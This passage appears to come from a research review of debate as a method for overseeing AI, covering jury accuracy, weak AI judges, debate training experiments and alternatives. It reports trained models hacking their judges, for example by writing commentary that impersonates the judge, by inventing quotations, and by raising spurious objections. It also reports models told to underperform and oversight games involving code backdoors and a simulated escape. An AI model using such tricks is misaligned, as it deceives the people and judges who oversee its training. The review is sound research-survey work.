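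Discussion did not help either. Among people who discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed it with two AI models, one assigned to each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Juries of AI models are cheaper, but their members tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors at 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models and around 0.7 in juries of MiniMax models. By the formula in *SLMJury* (2026), seven judges provide about as much information as one independent judge if the correlation is 0.95, and as about 1.3 if it is 0.7. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the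 time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

In a study by Carro and colleagues, discussing a debate raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were different models playing people of different backgrounds. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one. Forcing the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so it is unclear which helped, and they did not test voting in diverse panels.

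None of these juries faced debaters who were trying to exploit them. Debaters trained against a jury would look for mistakes that most of its members make. Even a large jury would fail in those cases, unless its members differ in ways that keep most of them from making the same mistake. On present evidence, using three people instead of one raises accuracy by about four points on questions where people are already right more often than not, and does not help where a debater has found a false belief that most of them hold.

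## Whether weaker AI judges gain from debate

Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply. In the human trial in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people spent over a thousand hours on about 6,500 judgments, or at least nine minutes each. At that rate, 100,000 verdicts would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so developers would need AI judges for most verdicts. Experimenters usually choose a judge weaker than the debaters, to stand in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

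In the experiments below, researchers prompted models to debate but did not train them to win. Weak AI judges gained a lot from debate when the debaters could quote a text the judges could not see. When judges and debaters had the same information, the gains were less reliable and seem to depend on whether the debaters are better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Debates about a hidden text

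The strongest early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued about a science-fiction story over three rounds of up to 150 words each. For every speech, the debater wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

The AI judge chose between two options. It was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story.

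The researchers also compared 20 versions of the debaters. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because training would reward debaters for persuading the judge. However, choosing the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a model than training does.

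Much of the benefit came from the quotations. Accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. It was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so the arguments seem to have helped the liar more than the judge. Extra rounds did not help. A liar could not forge a verified quotation, but few real disputes have such a check.

### When the judge has the same information

The same researchers had less success without a hidden text. They used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions, and debate did worse on nine of them than prompting GPT-4 well without debate. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates on general exam questions. Debate failed here even though models trained to be honest often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's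 job easier and gave debate an unfair advantage.

Kenton and colleagues tested the point more widely in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On the three tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answer for all but the weakest judge, though letting the judge read the article worked better still. On five other text tasks with no hidden information, covering mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, whether debate beat the unaided answer depended on the judge.

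| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to gain from debates between copies of itself. The middle two judges are closest to the situation debate is meant for. One gained slightly and the other did not, and the gain would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four judges tested. Newer judges have not clearly done better on this kind of question. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, only one of eight improved significantly.

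Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the cause was the judge's own logical error rather than obfuscation. The judge often made this error after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

The researchers then looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it preferred. That answer was right 84% of the time on the five text tasks without hidden information. In consultancy, judges believed the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Overall accuracy was no better with debate, and it was lower on the hidden-article tasks. Debate could still be the better choice for training if rewarding a wrong answer does more damage than failing to reward a right one.

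### A 2026 test on code and logic puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to the case where the judge can see everything, with much stronger models. Their tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy, the critic, accepted or rejected it. Neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The two then debated for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

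Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge put in that group that belong there) and recall (the share of answers belonging in that group that the judge put there). If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.43.

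The table gives gains in points, where one point is 0.01 macro-F1. The third column compares a full debate with consultancy. The last column compares a judge that sees the solution and the critic's first assessment with one that sees only the solution.

| Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone | Debate over consultancy | One critique over none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
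| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains are statistically significant for the first three pairs but not for the last two. The gap in problem-solving ability between debaters and judge does not explain this difference. The larger Qwen debaters solved 8.5 percentage points more problems than their judge, and the gpt-oss debaters solved 8.7 points more than theirs, yet debate helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all.

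How well the critic graded solutions, compared with the judge alone, better predicted whether debate helped. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better, so its assessments added nothing useful. In the other three, the critic was clearly better, and judges that saw its assessments scored within three points of it.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and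 accepted it with 99% confidence.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers drew it from the same five pairs that it explains. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairs, so nobody can tell whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a poor critic would help a judge that does. No person verified Claude's labels.

A further limitation, which matters more for safety, is that the experiment doesn't show how weak judges would respond to a deceptive critic. The judges did about as well as the critics, so a developer could have got the same accuracy by asking the critic directly. The reason to involve a weaker judge is that the critic may be untrustworthy, but these critics were free to give their honest opinion. The experiment therefore shows only that some weak judges can use honest criticism.

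### What the gains consist of

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. Combining the judges' error rates with the debaters' success rates gives the share of wrong solutions that each judge accepted. Debate cut this share from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Claude. That would be valuable in training, though a model could still be rewarded for many wrong answers.

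Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the three successful pairs, the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts and did not improve the score. Omitting them cut the cost per puzzle for the Claude pair from $1.55 to $0.76, and the cost per programming problem for the larger Qwen pair from about six cents to two. A second consultant did not produce the same benefit as a critic, making no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and making the smaller one worse.

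For a developer who only wants to grade answers, one round of criticism therefore seems a better use of resources than a full debate. Later rounds might still matter when a critic lies and someone has to expose the lie, which is the case the original theory of debate addressed.

### How to check before paying for debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. A developer could do this in five steps.

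1. Collect several hundred problems that resemble the intended work and have reliable answers, and let the stronger model attempt them.
2. Ask the judge to mark each attempt right or wrong without help.
3. Ask the critic to do the same. If its score is not clearly higher than the judge's, debate is unlikely to help.
4. Show the judge the critic's assessments and see whether its score rises towards the critic's.
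5. Read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge tested the critic's claims. Include some false criticisms, because a judge that believes everything will look good as long as the critic is right.

This is cheap compared with training a model. For the larger Qwen pair, judging about 980 solutions cost $16 without a critic and $21 with one, not counting the cost of producing the solutions. But a test with too few problems can hide a useful improvement. The margin of error on debate's gain was two to four points with nearly a thousand problems and eight to ten with 120 puzzles.

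The answers used to score judges also have to be right. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the rate at which judges accepted wrong programs from 30%, when they saw only the program, to 90%. The researchers traced this to unclear instructions and faulty tests, which failed programs that followed the instructions. Their later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

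A harder problem is that this check works only where somebody knows the answers. Elsewhere, a developer has to assume that a critic better than the judge at programming is also better at, say, finding flaws in a research plan, an assumption Elasky and colleagues did not test.

### What happens as the gap grows

A judge that can supervise today's debaters might fail with much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with four games in which one model supervises another: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

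On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better in debate, while the debaters' capability made little difference. On the fourth, neither made much difference. The small effect of debater capability is encouraging, but only to a limited extent, because a stronger liar also faced a stronger opponent.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the supervisor. They allowed for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every step must succeed. With the best number of steps for each game, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. All four rates fell further as the gap widened.

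A judge that tosses a coin gets half of all debates right, so debate's 51.7% success rate is less than two points better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other games, so comparing success rates directly favors debate. The 51.7% figure is also an unreliable forecast, because the models in the study spanned only 274 points, the estimate for a 400-point gap extends the trend beyond the data, and each set of debate questions had only 20 items. The result is still a reason to test debate at several gaps and measure how quickly the judge's advantage over chance disappears.

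### How the baseline changes the result

The same score can look like a success or a failure, as Elasky and colleagues' results for their larger Qwen pair show. They judged the same programming debates again with simpler instructions for the judge, and with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was also the debaters' model.

| Judge and instructions | Solution alone | After consultancy | After debate | Debate over consultancy |
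|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 | +7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | +1.9 points |

The score after debate hardly changes from row to row, but the judge's score without a critic rises, so debate's advantage shrinks from 14 points to about two, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Half of the original advantage disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests. The smaller judge had handled those instructions badly without a critic. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

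The second row is the fairest measure of debate's value for this pair. The last two rows use a judge as capable as the debaters, and a developer who trusted such a judge would need debate less. In the second row, debate beats consultancy by seven points and the unaided judge by ten, which is worthwhile but much less than the gain in the first row.

The hidden-text experiments have a similar problem. Judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, which is 22 points better than with consultancy but about 16 points worse than when they could read the story. Debate has failed if the judge could read the source in practice, but the comparison with consultancy is more relevant if the source is too long or too technical for the judge.

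A decision-maker should compare debate with the most capable judge they would trust, working without debaters. That judge should have the best known instructions and all the information it would have in real use. If the task is to grade a proposed answer, it should see the answer but no arguments for it. Ideally, it should also get as much computing power as the debate uses, for example to check the answer several times. A gain only over consultancy is not a good reason to fund debate.

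## Whether training models by debate makes them more accurate

Experiments with prompted debaters show how well a judge can use their arguments, but not what debaters would learn if they were rewarded for winning. Only a few groups have tested this. In the strongest experiment so far, by Google DeepMind, debate training raised peak accuracy on mathematics problems by about two percentage points over plain RLAIF and kept accuracy from falling later. Other groups have also found that a critic can help, but they disagree about whether the critic needs training too.

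### Training debaters to win

The first clear success came from New York University. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories hidden from the judge. They knew of one earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, which had not made judges significantly more accurate.

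Their model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo scored the debates that followed from each, and training made the model more likely to give the speech that led to the better scores.

The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, while the version that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four points from the imitation-only version to the fully trained one. When the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the same judge, accuracy did not improve.

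Rebuttals had little to do with this. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read two consultants arguing for opposite answers, and 77% in debates, where each side could also respond to the other. Debates with a single turn, which left no chance to respond, worked just as well as debates with two. The debaters mainly learned to use more evidence, quoting almost twice as many words in their speeches as before training, while the consultant increasingly repeated itself.

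Arnesen and colleagues measured whether the judge picked the right answer. They could not measure whether debate training made the debaters themselves more accurate, because they told each debater which answer to defend. A developer who plans to use the trained model without debate needs to know whether the model itself became more accurate.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues lets the model choose its own answer. One round of training works like this:

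1. The solver receives a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

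A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic under different instructions. It can reason before it writes, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers leave unchanged. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The solver's accuracy starts slightly below that and soon exceeds it.

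The researchers compared debate with plain RLAIF and with training on verified answers. They used the correct answers to track accuracy in all three set-ups, but trained on them only in the last.

### How large the gain is

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with RLAIF, while training on verified answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and verified answers. Out of 1,000 problems, the debate-trained model would solve about 21 more than the RLAIF model, and training on verified answers would add another 26. The gain is smaller than 45% might suggest because the whole gap was less than five percentage points.

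The estimate that debate closed 45% of the gap is also much less certain than the gain itself. The published intervals imply that debate's advantage is 2.1 points, give or take about 1.4, so it could have closed anywhere from roughly 15% to 75% of the gap. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes the results look more certain than they are. They also ran RLAIF three times, debate four times under slightly different rules, and training on verified answers only once.

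### Why stability may matter more than two points

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak, when the solver's reward under RLAIF kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to hack the judge, most often by adding commentary to its solution written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

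To track judge hacking, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is about 0.49. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing without solving more problems, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The solver's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 96%, but the coefficient drops to 0.20.

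Under RLAIF the coefficient fell steadily. Under debate it held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

A developer with the correct answers could stop RLAIF at its peak, but could also train on those answers directly, without a judge. Without the answers, the developer sees only a rising reward, which looks like progress even as accuracy falls. Comparing peaks therefore makes RLAIF look better than it would be in practice, where the alternative to debate's plateau is whatever level RLAIF has fallen to by the time training stops. That difference can be larger than two points.

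The RLAIF baseline may still be weaker than it could be. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of improving it without a critic. They had the judge compare pairs of solutions, and they made the solver set out its work in short numbered steps. Both did worse than ordinary RLAIF. A more obvious fix is to penalise solutions that impersonate the judge, since that was such a common trick. If this worked, a developer might get some of debate's stability with far fewer resources, though the solver might just find another trick.

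Kenton and colleagues hope that reducing reward hacking will also reduce misalignment. In their commentary on the experiment, they worry that a coding model that earns rewards by tampering with tests may come to act as if the ends justify the means, and they see preventing this as the main reason to train with debate. The experiment makes it plausible that debate could help, but it tested models only on mathematics.

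### Critics that win by persuasion

Debate also let the critic hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins regardless of what the solver writes, the solver learns little, because right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward.

The researchers fixed this with a word limit on critiques and a penalty that grew the further a critique went over it. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept accuracy stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

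The limit did not make the critic honest. Late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was right. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and claimed in bold type and capital letters that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. The critic ended up behaving the same way with or without those instructions, because training rewarded it only when the solver lost.

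Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about this, since they intend to keep only the solver's first answer from each debate. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They admit that their actual critic fell short of this ideal and that its tricks give little reason for confidence.

The word limit is a problem because a critic may be able to point out an algebra mistake in 150 words but could need many more to explain a subtle flaw in a research plan. The researchers also knew the game had gone wrong because they had the answers and could see accuracy collapse. A developer without answers would notice a critic that won nearly every time, but might miss a milder imbalance.

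It is also unclear why accuracy levelled off below the ceiling. When the researchers played earlier and later versions against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training, and the solver about 40%. To see whether the critic could do better, they froze the solver and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have changed too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn how to persuade it.

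Debate training also took longer to reach peak accuracy, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Giving the critic its own copy of the model might stop the two roles from interfering with each other, but it would double the memory required.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. It could then hardly solve problems on its own and had to rely on the debate. They also tested a version with a third turn, in which the solver answers the critique.

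With the weakened judge, the three-turn debate scored highest on both accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts, followed by the two-turn debate and then RLAIF. The extra turn brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with two turns. It brought no advantage with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

This is one of the more encouraging results for debate, because people who supervise very capable systems will be in a position like the weakened judge's. The transcripts are less encouraging. In two-turn debates, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easy to sway. In three-turn debates, the solver responded by writing in capital letters and making accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, and nobody has explained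 why.

### Models told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before, and by then the solver behaved just like one with ordinary instructions. The solver recovered in the same way when they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, even though that critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse.

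The researchers call this a relatively mild test, and it is weak evidence about models with hidden goals. A solver that is only following a prompt loses nothing by ignoring it once honest work earns more reward. Plain RLAIF also overcame the instruction, so the recovery is not specific to debate, although debate reached a higher peak. Brown, Kirch and colleagues, also in 2026, found that debate training restored accuracy more slowly on topics where they had told models to underperform, and that longer debates slowed the recovery further.

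### An experiment where judge hacking got worse

At about the same time, another team trained debaters on mathematics, using the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B and a weaker judge. Accuracy rose too, but Carro and colleagues note that the debaters learned to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues say that the critic won with spurious objections and that the hacking got worse.

Several differences might explain this. The Qwen experiment used easier problems, and before training the model could already solve most of them and recognise most wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team handicapped the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens, somewhat under 600 words. With so little room to reason, a critic may find it easier to bluff than to identify a real mistake. Google DeepMind used a stronger model and harder problems, and updated all the model's parameters in training.

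Kenton and colleagues emphasise these differences, but the word limit may be just as important. Their critic dominated the game until they restricted it. Both experiments therefore indicate that an unrestrained critic will exploit a weak judge. Neither experiment varied the models, the problems and the rules separately.

In the Qwen experiment, the solver's accuracy rose despite the hacking, whereas in Google DeepMind's unrestricted runs it collapsed. One possible explanation is that the solver learns from differences in reward, whatever the overall level. Suppose a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for being correct. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects 99% of both, correct solutions no longer earn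 more reward than wrong ones. Nobody has tested this explanation by following one model from the first situation to the second.

If this is correct, judges' accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether debate training is working, because a judge that is too harsh on all answers may still train a good solver, while one that accepts nearly every wrong answer will not.

### Whether the critic needs training

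Debate training is harder than ordinary training mostly because two players are learning at once. If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of that difficulty. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, tested this in 2026 without updating any model's weights. They approximated training with best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating many outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest.

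For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then select strongly for persuasive solutions, for damaging critiques, or for both, and measure how often the selected solution was correct. This cost roughly $500 per question.

Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems, another case of judge hacking. It raised accuracy by 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding a critic stopped accuracy from falling on the programming problems and also reduced hacking on formal proofs written in Lean. But selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference on any of the three tasks.

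Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. The researchers also compared debate with letting the solver think for longer. Debate did better on the programming problems and puzzles but worse on the proofs.

*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) also reports a negative result for competition. A model learned to defend legal arguments against a periodically updated copy of itself. A program verified both sides' citations, so neither could win by inventing a precedent. This makes the result less relevant to debates before a judge that a debater can fool.

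By contrast, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, and concluded that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. Those runs were preliminary and so are weaker evidence than the main result.

| Experiment | Debaters and task | How the researchers optimised them | Accuracy | Judge hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, hidden stories | Trained both sides to win | Judge's rose 4 points; debaters had assigned answers | None apparent in debate |
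| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, hard mathematics | Trained solver and critic | Solver's peak 2 points above RLAIF, then stable | Less than RLAIF, with a word limit |
| Concurrent experiment | Qwen3-30B-A3B, easier mathematics | Trained solver and critic | Solver's rose | Grew worse, through the critic |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, code, puzzles and proofs | Selected the best of many samples | A critic generally helped; optimising it added almost nothing | A critic reduced it on code and proofs |
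| Guan and Hou | Llama models up to 8B, long passages | Trained prover and estimator | No clear improvement | Too little learning to tell |

The difference between selecting outputs and training a model may explain part of the disagreement. During training, a solver can discover a trick on one question and reuse it on the next, and a fixed critic never adapts to it. A trained critic should be most useful in this situation, but the sampling experiment would miss it because best-of-*n* starts afresh on each question. The experiment's critics also had to write without reasoning first, so they often raised false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

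Arcadia Alignment does not treat its result as final either. The questions may have been too easy once a critic was present, or the selection too weak. There were also so few questions that a small benefit from optimising the critic could have gone undetected. For now, developers have good reason to try an untrained critic first, but there is little evidence that it will be enough for a long training run.

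The failure Guan and Hou reported has less bearing on this, because their models learned so little. Training even their 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps took four days, so a better test may be beyond most academic groups.

### Whether the benefit should last as models outgrow judges

Google DeepMind tested debate with a judge nearly as capable as the solver it judged. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems, and the debate-trained solver about 75%. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap in ability fairly small, but models could still improve faster than judges do.

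How worrying that is depends on what drives judge hacking. If hacking speeds up as the gap between model and judge widens, the problem will get worse as models advance. If it depends mainly on the quality of the judge, developers could limit it by improving their judges. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations by training two small models on school mathematics with a range of fixed judges, in 12 combinations.

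Wang took the wrong answers a judge would at first have rejected and measured what share it later accepted. For example, one judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training, so the model had learned to fool the judge on about 37% of the wrong answers it used to reject, or (47 − 16) ÷ (100 − 16).

The results suggest that a judge's quality matters more than its lead over the model being trained. Models fooled a judge less if, before training, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a rank correlation of −0.69). In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, a model fooled a weaker judge 3.5 times sooner than another model fooled a better judge, even though the weaker judge had the larger lead. Size was a poor guide to judge quality across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled share ranged from 37% to 85%.

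This is useful to someone choosing a judge, but it doesn't settle the question for debate. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model it was judging, and in the twelfth it could solve the problems about as well as the model could. Wang therefore never tested a judge that was clearly less capable than the model it was judging, which is when developers would most need debate. The forecasts by Engels and colleagues suggest that oversight gets harder as this gap in capability widens.

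Wang's judges also worked without a critic. In one wrong solution that the best of them accepted, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A critic could have pointed this out in a sentence, so judges might remain reliable for much longer in the same experiment with one. But as models improve, their remaining mistakes will be harder to explain to a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, they found that the ability to convince the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The solver could therefore earn rewards throughout a training run by exploiting a single weakness in the judge that the critic cannot counter.

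## What the same people and money could do instead

Debate's gains so far are modest, so the case for funding it depends heavily on what else the same researchers and computing power could achieve. Few of the alternatives would make debate unnecessary, because most address a different problem or could work alongside it. Automated alignment research, for example, needs debate or another way to check the work that AIs produce.

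| Approach | Problem it addresses | Relation to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | People can give only unreliable labels for work the model could do well | Could replace debate where models generalise well |
| Amplification | A task is too large for one person to supervise | Rival, but depends on splitting up questions, as debate does |
| Scientist AI | AI agents with goals may deceive people or seek power | Could replace debate if developers accepted AI systems that only answer questions |
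| Interpretability | A model's behaviour may not reveal what it knows or intends | Complement; might show that a debater is holding back |
| Learning theory | Nobody can reliably predict what training will produce | Debate needs it |
| Automated alignment research | There are too few human researchers and too little time | Needs debate or another way to check hard judgments |

Funders could also pay for monitoring of deployed systems, which is useful whatever method developers use in training.

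### Other ways to supervise stronger models

In weak-to-strong training, the model may outperform its supervisor because it learns the pattern behind the supervisor's labels without copying all of the mistakes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods, including this one and debate. They report that Burns and colleagues saw the effect on some tasks but not all, and that it was stronger when training also reinforced the model's confidence in its own predictions.

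Weak-to-strong training is cheaper than debate because it is ordinary fine-tuning with imperfect labels, whereas debate needs two players and a judge. If it worked reliably, developers would have little reason to use debate. But a model trained on a person's labels might learn the truth, or it might learn to predict what that person would say, including their mistakes. Developers can't easily tell which has happened when nobody knows the right answers. A debate at least gives the judge specific claims to check. Developers could also use both methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a paper on this by Lang, Huang and Li, called *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

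In amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems to solve. A new model then learns to match what the person and the systems achieved together, and the process repeats. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained this way, and attributed this to the cost of having a person split up every task. Amplification is also a poor backup for debate, because both methods would struggle if important research questions don't break into parts that people can judge.

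Scientist AI is a more radical alternative. It would answer questions with probabilities and, having no goals of its own, would have no reason to deceive anyone. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong incentive not to use them. They also say that goals might emerge anyway in a capable enough system. LawZero is still building its version, so there are no results yet to compare with debate's training experiments. If it worked, it could also monitor other companies' agents and might make a good judge for debates.

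### Interpretability and learning theory

In representation engineering, one kind of interpretability research, people show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. One of the more promising recent results concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in many other areas. Dung and Mai cite 2025 work that traced this to internal features associated with "evil" characters the model had learned about before fine-tuning. They think representation engineering could probably guard against emergent misalignment.

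In an update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activity into understandable concepts. The team also gave the tool lower priority.

Interpretability might reveal that a debater knows a counterargument and is not using it. UK AISI's safety case needs evidence on this point and has no good way to get it. A funder who thinks exploration hacking is the main obstacle to debate might therefore do more for debate by paying for interpretability than for another debate experiment. Interpretability is still not a substitute for debate, because it does not tell a judge whether a research paper is right.

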